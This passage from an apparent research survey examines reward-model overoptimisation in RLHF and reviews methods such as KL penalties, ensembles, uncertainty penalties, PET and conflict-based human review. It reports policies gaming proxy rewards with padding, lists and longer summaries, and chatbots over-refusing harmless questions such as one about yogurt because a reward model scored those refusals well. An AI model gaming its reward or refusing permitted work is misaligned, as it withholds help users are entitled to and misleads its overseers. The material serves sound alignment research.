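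The penalty also doesn't depend on how many answers of a given kind judges have compared, as Buckman and colleagues pointed out. Suppose the reference model writes each of two kinds of answer 0.1% of the time. Judges have compared thousands of answers of the first kind, written by other models, and none of the second. Raising either kind to 50% of the policy's output adds the same 2.8 nats of KL divergence.

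Results from the two methods above fit this explanation. With BSPO, the gold score was still rising at KL divergences well beyond those where policies with a KL penalty began to overoptimise. Ackermann and colleagues improved results by moving the reference point away from the policy that generated the reward data, even with the original reward model. This suggests that the usual penalty blocked some changes that the reward model could score accurately. Weakening the penalty alone also helped, but less than their full method.

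### Accuracy among the best answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a different account of overoptimisation in *Chasing the Tail*. They argue that it depends mainly on whether a reward model can tell excellent answers from merely good ones, and that the model's accuracy on other answers has little effect.

They measure an answer's true quality by its rank among the reference model's answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and assume that the proxy puts the same answers in a different order. The policy that maximises the proxy reward with a KL penalty of strength β then has this average true quality:

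average true quality = ∫ q(u) e^(u/β) du ÷ ∫ e^(u/β) du, for u from 0 to 1

Here q(u) is the true quality of the answer that the proxy ranks at u. The exponential gives most weight to answers the proxy ranks near the top. Reordering the answers doesn't change the KL divergence, so it is fair to compare different mistakes at the same β.

The average true quality is also the chance that the policy's answer beats a random answer from the reference model. The table gives this chance, calculated from the formula, for four rankings.

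| Proxy's ranking | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65.7% | 80.7% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Worst half in reverse order | 63.4% | 79.2% | 89.8% | 98.0% |
| Best tenth in reverse order | 65.6% | 80.3% | 89.0% | 91.9% |
| Best half in reverse order | 59.7% | 63.2% | 59.5% | 52.0% |

Optimisation gets stronger from left to right. Reversing the worst half has little effect, while reversing the best half produces a rise and fall like the one Gao's team measured.

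However, the result depends on the kind of mistake the proxy makes. In the second row, the worst answers swap ranks only with one another, so none gets a high score. If the proxy instead ranked the worst 1% of answers above all the others, 39% of the policy's answers would come from that 1% at β = 0.02. To be accurate at the top, the proxy must be accurate about every answer it scores highly, including bad answers from regions with little data.

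Zhang and colleagues tested their account with rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria for a particular prompt. One language model writes the rubric and another checks which criteria an answer meets. To improve a rubric, the first model compares two answers and adds criteria that distinguish them. The researchers took these pairs from either a good model or a stronger, "great" one. They then trained a policy on each set of rubrics and compared its answers with those of a stronger version of the same model. The accuracy columns show how often the rubrics agreed with the judge about which of two answers was better.

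| Rubrics refined with | Accuracy, better answers | Accuracy, worse answers | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pairs | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

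Accuracy can be below 50% because ties count as mistakes. The second and third rows are the most informative. The great pair improved accuracy more on the better answers and less on the worse ones, and produced the better policy in both subjects. But the last row has higher win rates than the row above it, despite lower accuracy on the better answers. The refined rubrics also delayed overoptimisation in longer training runs.

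These results don't rule out the coverage account, because excellent answers are also rare in the data. The reference model seldom writes them, which Zhang and colleagues give as one reason reward models are inaccurate among the best answers. Adding excellent answers therefore improves coverage and accuracy among the best answers at the same time. Excellent answers are also closer in quality, which makes them harder to rank however much data there is.

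Dai and colleagues, conversely, separated familiar answers from unfamiliar ones but did not hold quality fixed, so the unfamiliar answers may simply have been harder to compare.

A negative result from Zhang and colleagues counts against the simplest version of the coverage account. They trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model on 5,000 of the policy's own answers and 5,000 from other models, and the extra answers didn't make it better at guiding the policy. They suspect that such a model learns superficial features of the other models' writing. Other teams have succeeded with up to 20 million high-quality examples, so the dataset may also have been too small.

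An experiment could separate the two accounts by varying quality and rarity independently. Researchers would take answers with equal gold scores, include many of some kinds and few of others in the reward model's training data, and then train a policy against that reward model. If rarity itself matters, the reward model should be less accurate on the rare kinds, even when they are no better than the common ones. Adding rare bad answers to the training data should then also improve the policy, provided the reward model had been scoring them highly.

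## Picking the best of many answers to a maths problem

A maths problem has a known answer, so researchers can set the true reward to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, without a gold reward model or a human judge. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) uses such problems to study best-of-N and a way of correcting it. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, wrote up to 512 answers to each problem, and an open reward model from the OpenAssistant chatbot project picked one.

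The experiments used three test sets. GSM8K has school-level word problems, MATH-500 has harder problems with more steps, and BIG-Bench Hard has difficult reasoning tasks outside mathematics.

### More answers to choose from, fewer correct choices

On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. On BIG-Bench Hard, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. A larger set of candidates contains at least as many correct answers, so accuracy fell because the reward model got worse at picking them out. Yu and colleagues also tried newer reward models of similar size on GSM8K, and accuracy again rose and then fell.

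A developer could stop at the best N, but finding it requires problems with known answers, and the best N may differ from one kind of problem to another.

### Detecting unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues' explanation is that a larger N brings in stranger answers, on which the reward model's scores are unreliable. Their correction, which they call caution, lowers the score of an answer that looks unfamiliar. It needs a detector, which they build as follows:

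1. The language model writes answers to questions from the GSM8K training set. Nobody has to mark them.
2. The reward model reads each answer, and the researchers record its internal features, the list of numbers that its tenth layer produces.
3. They train a second, simpler network to predict those features from the same text.

The second network learns to predict the features of typical answers. On an unusual answer its predictions are worse, so the size of its error measures how unfamiliar the answer is. The corrected score is:

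corrected score = proxy reward − λ × prediction error

The idea comes from research on exploration, where a similar error is used as a bonus to encourage an agent to seek out situations it hasn't seen. Caution uses the error as a penalty instead. Calculating the error takes about as much computation as calculating the proxy reward.

Yu and colleagues rescaled the reward and the detector's error to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In their experiments a λ of 1 means using the detector alone, so λ seems to be the detector's weight and 1 − λ the reward model's. Suppose λ is 0.8. A long, odd answer with a reward of 2 and an error of 1.5 scores 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = −0.8. A familiar answer with a reward of −0.5 and an error of −1 scores 0.7, so it ranks higher.

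The table gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Test set | Reward model alone | Detector alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

Caution removed most of the fall on GSM8K and raised the peak by about three points. The detector was trained only on GSM8K questions, but it also helped on the other two test sets.

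The choice of features matters a good deal. Random network distillation, the exploration method that inspired caution, predicts the output of a network with random weights instead of a reward model's features. The next table compares the two on GSM8K at N = 512, using a separate set of runs.

| λ | Predicting reward model features | Predicting random features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reward model alone) | 71.2% | 71.2% |
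| 0.2 | 72.5% | 71.3% |
| 0.4 | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| 0.6 | 80.2% | 73.1% |
| 0.8 | 81.0% | 74.9% |
| 1 (detector alone) | 79.8% | 72.9% |

A more accurate predictor also isn't necessarily better at detecting strange answers. Predictors with the reward model's full architecture had about half the prediction error of simpler ones, but final accuracy was 78% to 80% with them and 81% to 82% with the simpler ones. If a network predicts the features of strange answers as well as those of ordinary ones, its prediction error can't be used to tell them apart.

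### Unfamiliar, or just badly formatted?

The instructions for GSM8K told the language model to put its final number after four hash signs. Yu and colleagues discuss a wrong answer that the reward model scored near the top of 1,000 candidates. The answer was long and had numbered steps, but it mixed up who did half as much laundry as whom and left out the hash signs. With caution, it dropped to 996th place, and a short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th place to first.

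Both answers fit the explanation that the reward model overvalues unfamiliar text. They also fit a simpler one, that the reward model's score doesn't depend on the format and the detector flags answers that lack it. Yu and colleagues say that on easier problems most answers contain the right number but not all follow the format, and that the detector at least filters out those that don't. So some of the improvement probably comes from better formatting rather than better mathematics.

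The very low scores on BIG-Bench Hard also suggest a formatting problem. Many of its tasks offer a short list of options, so random guessing would score far above 1.7%. Most of the answers that the reward model chose from 512 candidates may have lacked a final answer in a usable form. This could be tested by removing badly formatted answers with a simple text filter before the reward model chooses among the rest. If accuracy still fell as N grew, formatting couldn't be the whole cause.

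The detector also doesn't directly measure how well the reward model's training data cover an answer. Yu and colleagues train it on the language model's own answers as a stand-in for those data. An answer can be typical of this language model and still be unlike anything in the reward model's data, or the reverse. The experiment shows that a reward model does worse on answers that are unusual for the language model, which is slightly different from showing that it does worse on answers missing from its training data.

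### When the reward model makes the choice worse

On MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, the detector did better alone than in combination with the reward model, even though it picks the most typical answer without assessing correctness. Adding the proxy reward moved the choice towards wrong answers, and on BIG-Bench Hard it halved the final accuracy. If the proxy reward had contained useful information about which candidate was right, giving it some weight should have helped, as it did on GSM8K.

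The penalty also failed to remove the reward model's mistakes on these problems. Either the reward model overvalued wrong answers that looked familiar, or it overvalued unfamiliar ones by more than the penalty subtracted. A larger λ would fix the second kind of mistake, but as λ grows, the method depends more and more on the detector alone. Yu and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of the problems, which leaves the reward model relying on superficial signs of quality.

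Even on GSM8K, the reward model contributed little. In the second table, at N = 512, the detector alone was 8.6 points more accurate than the reward model alone, and combining the two at the best λ added only another 1.2 points.

Picking the most typical answer works when the language model is usually right, or at least when its correct answers look more typical than its wrong ones. It can't find a correct solution that the model writes only once in 500 attempts and in an unusual way, and finding such solutions is the main reason to draw 500 answers.

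Yu and colleagues also prove that caution helps in a simplified model. Each answer is a list of normally distributed features, only some of which affect the true reward. The reward model weights those features correctly but also gives credit for irrelevant ones. If this undeserved credit varies as much as the true reward, best-of-N gets 71% of the best candidate's true reward, however large N is. With caution, the shortfall stays below a fixed limit as N grows, while the best candidate's true reward keeps rising, so the percentage approaches 100.

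In this model, the true reward never falls under ordinary best-of-N, so the model leaves out the main phenomenon. It also assumes that unfamiliar features have no effect on the true reward, so rejecting an unfamiliar answer never means losing a better one.

### Ensembles of reward models

In 2023, the usual way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty was to train several and see where they disagreed. For *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data. The five differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and in the order of the examples. They tried three ways of combining the scores:

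- the average
- the lowest score
- the average minus a multiple of the variance between the five scores

The experiments used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters and best-of-N with N up to 12,500. Ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% over a typical single reward model, and by about 75% when the researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among human judges. The gold score never fell with the lowest-score and variance rules. It did fall with the average when the labels were noisy, because one member that badly overvalues an answer can raise the average enough for that answer to win.

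In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. Coste and colleagues also measured the variance in the five models' scores for the policy's answers. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5 times when the policy maximised the average score, but only by 20% under the variance rule. Optimisation seems to favour answers on which the reward models are unreliable, unless the objective penalises those answers.

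Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. At each of three model sizes, they trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and turned each into five reward models. For a given task and size, all 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-back pairs. But when two reward models from different language models were each used to pick the best of 16 answers, their choices differed more than half the time.

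The disagreement is useful because it shows that the errors are partly independent. Summaries chosen by best-of-N with a single reward model beat the initial policy's in 85.3% of cases. The figure was 87.3% with five reward models built on the same language model and 90% with five built on different ones. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged these comparisons, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that such a judge can miss overoptimisation that an independent one detects.

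Ensembles didn't prevent errors that all the members shared. When the researchers trained a chatbot on an ensemble's average score, lists rose to about 50% of its answers, although they made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data. Summaries doubled in length. A policy trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left fewer chances to be wrong.

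A simple formula shows the limit. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a shared part and an independent part. With k members:

variance of the average's error = shared variance + independent variance / k

Adding members shrinks only the second term, the independent part. Disagreement between members also reflects only that part, so penalizing it doesn't reduce the shared part. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a corresponding result for policies. As an ensemble grows, the policy trained on it converges to the one that is best for the members' average reward, including any bias they share.

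Eisenstein and colleagues explain why shared errors may be worst where data are sparse. Ensembles usually estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it for inputs far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so two ensemble members can rank answers identically but give the same answer scores ten points apart. Taking the lowest score would then always mean using the same member's score. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a small term to the loss that keeps the two scores in each pair centred on zero.

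Ensembles also multiply the compute required. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces it by giving one network three output layers that each produce a score, and finds that this still mitigates overoptimisation. But members that share a network probably share more errors, as Eisenstein and colleagues' comparison of language models suggests.

Caution needs only one reward model and doesn't depend on disagreement between models, so it can flag a strange answer even if every reward model would overvalue it. That makes it a plausible remedy for shared errors. But Yu and colleagues compared it only with other rules for choosing among candidates, not with an ensemble, so nobody knows which would do better on the same problems.

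### A range of scores instead of one

Caution and the ensemble rules all subtract something from a score, without saying why it should be that amount. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the amount from a general principle. Their reward model gives each answer a probability distribution over possible rewards, r. The distribution could come from an ensemble, with equal probability on each member's score. They then replace the distribution with a single number:

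adjusted reward = −β × log(average of e^(−r/β))

The formula comes from imagining an opponent who can change the probabilities to make the answer look worse. The opponent tries to minimise the expected reward under the changed probabilities plus a penalty of β for each unit of KL divergence from the original ones. The adjusted reward is the lowest total the opponent can reach. When β is small, the penalty for changing the probabilities is small and the adjustment is severe.

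Suppose β is 1 and an answer's reward is equally likely to be 4 or −1. The average of e^(−r) is (0.018 + 2.718) / 2 = 1.368, and its logarithm is 0.31, so the adjusted reward is −0.31. An answer whose reward is certain to be 1 has an adjusted reward of 1, so it is picked even though the uncertain answer has a higher average reward of 1.5.

The ensemble rules are special cases of this formula. It approaches the average as β grows and the lowest possible score as β shrinks. If the distribution is normal, the formula becomes the average minus 1/(2β) times the variance, which is the variance rule with that multiplier. The table applies the exact formula and the variance rule to the uncertain answer above.

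| β | Exact formula | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 1 | −0.31 | −1.63 |
| 0.1 | −0.93 | −29.75 |

The uncertain answer beats the certain one only if β is above about 6. At low values of β, the variance rule gives a score below −1, the worst reward the answer could have. Hahami and colleagues point out that no opponent could justify such a score. They still recommend the variance rule as a default, because small ensembles give too little information about the distribution's shape. With five members, even the variance estimate is uncertain by about 71%.

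Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the strength of the KL penalty, so they don't have to tune a separate multiplier. A developer who penalises divergence less would then automatically be more pessimistic, which makes sense because the policy will move further from familiar answers. But the two numbers serve different purposes, and Hahami and colleagues accept that they needn't be equal.

The same probability distribution can also support raising an uncertain answer's score instead of lowering it. If the signs in the formula are reversed, the uncertain answer gets 3.31, well above the certain one. Hahami and colleagues derive this optimistic version from a standard Bayesian account of reinforcement learning that treats a high reward as evidence that an answer is optimal. Lowering a score because of uncertainty therefore requires a further reason, such as fear that the probabilities themselves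 are wrong.

The formula also does not correct errors that the reward models share. If five reward models all give a bad answer a score of 8, the distribution has only one value, so the adjusted reward is also 8. Hahami and colleagues say the method depends on the stated uncertainty matching the real uncertainty. Standard training makes this difficult because it records only which answer a judge chose, whether the judge was 51% or 99% sure. They suggest training on the judge's degree of confidence instead.

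### Uncertain answers are not always bad

All these methods lower the score of an uncertain answer, even though it may be excellent. In the example above, a developer who faced many such choices would earn more on average by always taking the uncertain answer.

Averages from a correct Bayesian calculation already allow for the optimizer's curse, so the curse isn't a complete reply to this. If the probabilities were right, choosing the answer with the highest average would give the most true reward, and any further pessimism would lower it. Pessimism is worthwhile when the probabilities are unreliable, or when a very bad answer does much more harm than a very good one does good.

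Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, takes a milder approach, which shrinks an uncertain value instead of subtracting from it:

adjusted value = estimated value / (1 + λ × uncertainty)

The uncertainty combines disagreement among the agent's own value estimates with disagreement among the people who rate its behaviour. A positive value stays positive after the discount for uncertainty, however large that uncertainty is, so the agent can still choose a very promising action. As the agent gathers experience and its estimates converge, the part of the discount that comes from those estimates shrinks, and the agent can come to favour an action it avoided at first.

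Singha tested this in small grids where the agent could reach a goal worth 10 points or repeatedly collect points from traps that the true reward penalised. In the largest grid, the agent visited the traps 274 times in the last 100 episodes, compared with about 4,290 for a standard algorithm. In a smaller grid, measuring uncertainty without discounting reduced trap visits only from 16.2 to 13.5. Discounting by the agent's own disagreement reduced them to 4, and using both kinds of disagreement brought them close to zero.

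These results don't answer the objection, because the experiment assumes that uncertain rewards are wrong. Singha programmed one of the three simulated annotators to reward the traps erratically and another to rate them as moderately appealing, so the annotators disagreed about the traps by design. The method's formal justification also assumes that the expected error in the reward has an upper limit that rises with uncertainty.

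Avoiding the traps also didn't produce a good policy by the end of training in the smaller grid. The average true return was −4.0, much better than the standard algorithm's −19.8 but still negative. Singha reports a remaining gap of 3.2 between the observed and true returns, although the returns, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1. Further tests used simulated walking robots, and none used a language model.

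Dividing a score by its uncertainty would be risky with a reward model trained on comparisons, because only differences between its scores mean anything. Suppose an uncertain answer scores 4 and a certain one scores 1, and only the uncertain answer's score is reduced, by dividing it by 5. The certain answer wins by 1 to 0.8. Subtracting 5 from both original scores changes none of the reward model's predictions, but the uncertain answer then gets −1/5 = −0.2 and the certain one gets −4, so the uncertain answer wins. Division makes sense only if zero has a fixed meaning, as in a game with points. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty avoids this problem.

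### Lowering only the scores that the data leave open

Pessimism can also prevent real improvement, because much better answers than the reference model's will usually be different ones. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, respond by building the pessimism into the reward model. They call their method PET, for pessimistic reward fine-tuning. It starts from an ordinary reward model and repeats these steps:

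1. A language model writes 64 answers to a prompt, and the current reward model picks the one it scores highest.
2. The algorithm lowers that answer's score relative to an answer from the reference model.
3. It also adjusts the reward model to keep fitting the human comparisons.

The last step limits the pessimism. If judges have often preferred a kind of answer, lowering its score makes the reward model worse at predicting their choices, so the score stays high. A high score that nothing in the data supports can be lowered without making the model's predictions worse. In the three-option problem from earlier, lowering option 1's score to match option 2's would raise the total loss by about 111, because it would contradict 1,000 comparisons. Lowering option 3's score from five points above option 1's to match it would raise the loss by only 0.69.

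Xu and colleagues then trained policies on a summarisation task, with and without a KL penalty. The table gives the share of summaries that a larger language model preferred to a human-written one, followed by the KL divergence from the reference model.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (KL 9.2) | 7.2% (KL 192.6) |
| PET | 36.0% (KL 11.6) | 40.8% (KL 114.0) |

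Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model produced a terrible policy and PET's reward model produced a good one. The PET policy did well even at a divergence of 114 from the reference model, about 12 times that of the best policy from the ordinary reward model. Like the BSPO results, this suggests that distance from the reference model isn't harmful in itself. Adding a KL penalty to PET reduced the win rate by almost five points, which supports the objection to pessimism.

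The practical gain on this task was small, though. An ordinary reward model with a KL penalty scored 40.2%, against 40.8% for PET without one, so the penalty had prevented little improvement. PET had a larger lead on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where the model that labelled the training data also provided the true reward. It scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty and 95.0 for DPO, a method that trains directly on preference pairs. All the policies and reward models for summarisation had only about 1 billion parameters.

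PET also improved best-of-N on summaries. With 64 candidates, its win rate was 39.2%, compared with 32.0% for the ordinary reward model. The ordinary model's win rate was still rising at 128 candidates, where it reached 34.2%, while PET's was roughly flat from 16 candidates upwards. PET therefore chose better summaries throughout the range, but there was no fall like the one on GSM8K for it to prevent. A test with many more candidates would show whether PET can also prevent such a fall on summaries.

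Xu and colleagues prove that the policy PET selects does nearly as well as any best-of-N policy that the preference data cover, if some setting of the reward model reproduces the true reward. The guarantee doesn't extend to policies the data don't cover, so PET, like other pessimistic methods, can still reject an excellent answer of a kind missing from the data.

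## Harm categories missing from the reward model's data

In *Targeting Misalignment*, Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025) directly controlled what a reward model's training data covered by leaving out whole kinds of harm. The experiments on chatbots and maths problems instead inferred coverage from signs such as improbable tokens or unfamiliar text.

The experiment used PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of about 82,000 pairs of answers. Each pair has a label for the safer answer and tags from a list of 19 harm categories. The reward model had 1 billion parameters and was trained on eight of the categories. The reference model was a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on seven categories, one of which was also in the reward model's set. The reward model therefore had no training data for 11 categories, and the reference model had none for five of those 11.

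Two of the examples published by Liu and colleagues come from harm categories that were missing from both models' training data. In one, a user asks how to dispose of toxic chemicals without being found out, and the answer helps. The reward model scored this answer at +3.91, above the +3.48 it gave a safe answer that urged a violent user to find other ways of handling anger, although violence was in its training data. In the other, a user asks how to trick people into military service, and the answer says that recruits must understand the dangers and consent. Liu and colleagues count this answer as acceptable, but the reward model scored it at −3.69, below the −1.95 it gave a harmful answer about human trafficking, which was in its training data.

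So the errors went in both directions. Scores for different prompts aren't strictly comparable, because the Bradley-Terry loss compares only answers to the same prompt. Training pushes a policy towards the toxic-waste answer only if that answer outscores safer answers to the same question, but the examples include only one answer per question. Four chosen examples also can't show how common such errors are.

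### Why an unknown harm can pass as safe

A reward model learns to penalise the harms that appear in its comparisons. Suppose a very simple one uses this formula, where each feature is 1 if an answer has it and 0 if not:

score = 2 × caution − 4 × weapons − 4 × drugs + w × toxic waste

In a simple example, a reward model scores an answer by adding the weights of its features. It has learned a weight of +2 for cautious phrases such as "be careful", which are more common in safer answers, and −4 for harmful content about weapons. Gradient descent changes a feature's weight only when the two answers in a training pair differ in that feature. No training pair mentions toxic waste, so the weight for harmful content about toxic waste stays at its starting value of zero. A harmful answer about weapons with a cautious phrase therefore scores −2, while an equally harmful answer about toxic waste with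 the same phrase scores +2. A plain refusal scores 0, so a policy trained on this score learns to give the harmful answer about toxic waste instead of refusing.

Liu and colleagues suggest only that the missing category may have led the reward model to misclassify the answer as harmless. The formula describes one way this could happen. The real answer included advice about protective clothing, which the reward model might have rewarded as caution. The low score for the recruitment answer needs another explanation, perhaps that its wording resembled a harm the reward model had learned to penalise.

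A neural network could also learn a general idea of harm and apply it to new categories, which would make the omission less serious. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) tested a much larger omission. They trained 54 small reward models on HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons with separate parts for helpfulness and harmlessness. The models trained only on the helpfulness part preferred the correct refusal in 0.2% of test pairs about dangerous requests and 18.7% of pairs about offensive ones.

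Reward models trained without these harm categories did far worse than guessing, so they consistently overvalued harmful answers. A missing penalty alone doesn't explain this. Comparisons about helpfulness probably teach a reward model to prefer full answers to refusals, which gives harmful answers positive credit.

### Measuring conflict with the reference model

A developer usually doesn't know which harms are missing. To find them, Liu and colleagues compare each answer's proxy reward with its log-probability, the logarithm of the probability that the reference model gives it. They standardise both numbers by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation:

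conflict score = |standardised proxy reward − standardised log-probability|

They also check whether the two models rank a set of answers to the same prompt in the same order:

rank agreement = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

This measure runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Liu and colleagues call it the Kendall-Tau distance, although higher values mean more agreement.

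Suppose proxy rewards average 0 with a standard deviation of 2, and log-probabilities average −350 with a standard deviation of 50. The reference model writes four answers of similar length to the toxic-waste question. Standardised values are in brackets.

| Answer | Proxy reward | Log-probability | Conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions | 4 (2.0) | −420 (−1.4) | 3.4 |
| Advice on legal disposal | 1 (0.5) | −320 (0.6) | 0.1 |
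| Refusal with a long explanation | −1 (−0.5) | −300 (1.0) | 1.5 |
| Irrelevant rambling | −3 (−1.5) | −370 (−0.4) | 1.1 |

The average conflict score is 1.5. The two models rank two of the six pairs of answers in the same order and four in the opposite order, so the rank agreement is (2 − 4) / 6 = −0.33. Most of the conflict comes from the harmful answer, which the reward model ranks first and the reference model ranks last.

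### Sending the conflicts to people

Liu and colleagues use these measures to decide which answers people should judge:

1. The reference model writes several answers to each training prompt.
2. The algorithm selects a prompt and all its answers if the rank agreement is below one threshold and the average conflict score is above another.
3. If it selects more answers than people have time to judge, it keeps those with the highest average conflict.
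4. People judge the answers, and the developers refit the reward model to these judgements.
5. The developers train the policy on the new reward model, and can then repeat the process.

The experiments used eight answers per prompt, a single round and no limit on the number of judgements. The judgements came from either a gold reward model trained on every harm category or GPT-4o, rather than from people.

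They also tested the method on helpfulness, training the reference model and the reward model on different 30% subsets of the HH-RLHF helpfulness data, with some shared prompts. The gold model was RM-Mistral-7B, which is a less reliable standard because He and colleagues found that it has biases such as rewarding padding.

The comparison included RSO, which filters answers by the original proxy reward, and ordinary PPO with the original reward model. Another version sent as many answers for judgement as the conflict method selected at each threshold, but chose them at random. The table shows average gold scores when the gold model also supplied the judgements. The conflict thresholds were 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 for safety, and 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 for helpfulness.

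| Method | Safety (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no new judgements | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| RSO | 2.84 | −1.02 |
| Random answers, low threshold | 2.27 | 0.22 |
| Random answers, middle threshold | 2.29 | 0.51 |
| Random answers, high threshold | −0.64 | 1.03 |
| High-conflict answers, low threshold | 1.59 | 2.33 |
| High-conflict answers, middle threshold | 1.60 | 2.31 |
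| High-conflict answers, high threshold | −2.90 | 3.36 |

Choosing high-conflict answers worked better than choosing at random at every threshold on both tasks. This was also true when GPT-4o supplied the judgements, with a best safety score of −3.53, so the advantage doesn't depend on the same model supplying the judgements and scoring the results. But random choice produced between 55% and 71% of the improvement over PPO, which means much of the benefit came from having new judgements, however the answers were chosen.

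The conflict method and the random version both improved at higher thresholds, which select fewer answers. Liu and colleagues take the conflict method's improvement as evidence that it finds the answers that matter most. But a smaller random sample shouldn't be more informative than a larger one, so the random version's improvement needs another explanation. Between the low and high thresholds, it improved about 65% as much as the conflict method on safety and 79% as much on helpfulness. Fitting the reward model to too many new judgements may have harmed it, or the runs may vary a lot by chance. The results table doesn't report variation between runs.

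After training with the low threshold on safety, the average conflict between the policy and the gold model was 0.0003, but their rank agreement was only 0.002. These figures are also hard to interpret, because two nearly identical sets of standardised scores should put answers in nearly the same order. Both figures would be close to zero if the policy wrote almost the same answer every time, leaving little to rank. In that case, some of the safety improvement might come from the policy losing most of the variety in its answers.

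The scores are averages over the whole test set, so they don't show how much the omitted categories improved. A more direct test would report scores for those categories separately and include a reward model trained on all 19 categories.

### Is the reference model a useful second opinion?

A log-probability measures how likely a model is to write an answer, not how safe the answer is. Comparing it with the proxy reward makes sense only if the reference model's training has already made good answers more likely. Liu and colleagues gave their reference model safety training in seven categories, so it had some relevant knowledge. A model trained only to predict web text might assign high log-probabilities to harmful answers.

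In two of the four examples, the harm category was missing from both models' training data, and the reference model was right. It gave a low probability to the toxic-waste answer and a high one to the acceptable recruitment answer. In the other two examples, the reward model was right and the reference model was wrong. The reference model gave a low probability to the safe answer about violence and a high one to the harmful answer about trafficking. People who judged these two answers would spend time only to confirm the reward model's scores.

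Liu and colleagues argue that conflicts often mean shared ignorance. But a conflict can also arise when only one model is ignorant, as in those two examples, or by chance. If the two standardised scores were unrelated and normally distributed, the average conflict over eight answers would typically be 1.13. It would exceed 1.4 for about 18% of prompts and 1.6 for about 7%, before the check on rank agreement removed some of them.

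Errors that the reward model and the policy share are more dangerous than false alarms, which waste people's time. If a harmful answer has a standardised reward of 1.5 and a standardised log-probability of 1.4, its conflict score is 0.1, so a human judge is unlikely to see it. The policy already writes such answers often, and training will make them more common. Both models in this experiment came from the Pythia family, so they may have shared more errors than unrelated models would.

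Repeating the process makes the reference model a less independent check on the reward model, because the newly trained policy replaces the reference model after each round. That policy was trained to raise the proxy reward, so it will tend to favor the same outputs as the reward model, even where the reward model is wrong. If the KL penalty is weak and training reaches its optimum, the proxy reward largely determines the new log-probabilities, so the two no longer conflict, whether or not the reward is correct. Developers could avoid this by using the original reference model in every round.

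### Refusals that earn a reward

A reward model can be too lenient when its training data leave out a kind of harm, and too strict when they leave out harmless questions. For example, Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, trained chatbots to follow instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". When the instruction put most of the weight on harmlessness, chatbots trained on HH-RLHF prompts refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt.

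The harmlessness reward model used in training gave these refusals positive scores. A second harmlessness reward model, which the researchers had kept out of training, gave them negative scores. By the second model's scores, putting more weight on harmlessness eventually made the chatbots less harmless as well as less helpful. This affected every training method compared, because they all used the same reward model.

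Lee and colleagues call this a pathology of the reward model and don't attribute it to thin coverage. That explanation is an inference, but good evidence supports it. According to the model's description page, Hugging Face's *gpt2 large harmless reward model*, the training data came only from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. The page also reports a test accuracy of 73.7%, close to that of larger models, so the usual test did not reveal the problem.

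The harmlessness data came from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains that a reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good score on these prompts. Learning to refuse was also easier than learning to be helpful. Training moved the policy's harmlessness scores into the upper tail of those in the comparison data, where examples were rare, while its helpfulness scores stayed within the normal range.

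Tanwar and Atanasova provide more direct evidence on this. They tested their reward models on XSTest, which contains harmless questions that look dangerous and questions that a chatbot should refuse. The table shows how often the reward models preferred the right answer.

| Comparisons used in training | Harmless questions | Questions to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 5.8% | 98.7% |
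| Both | 63.9% | 86.1% |
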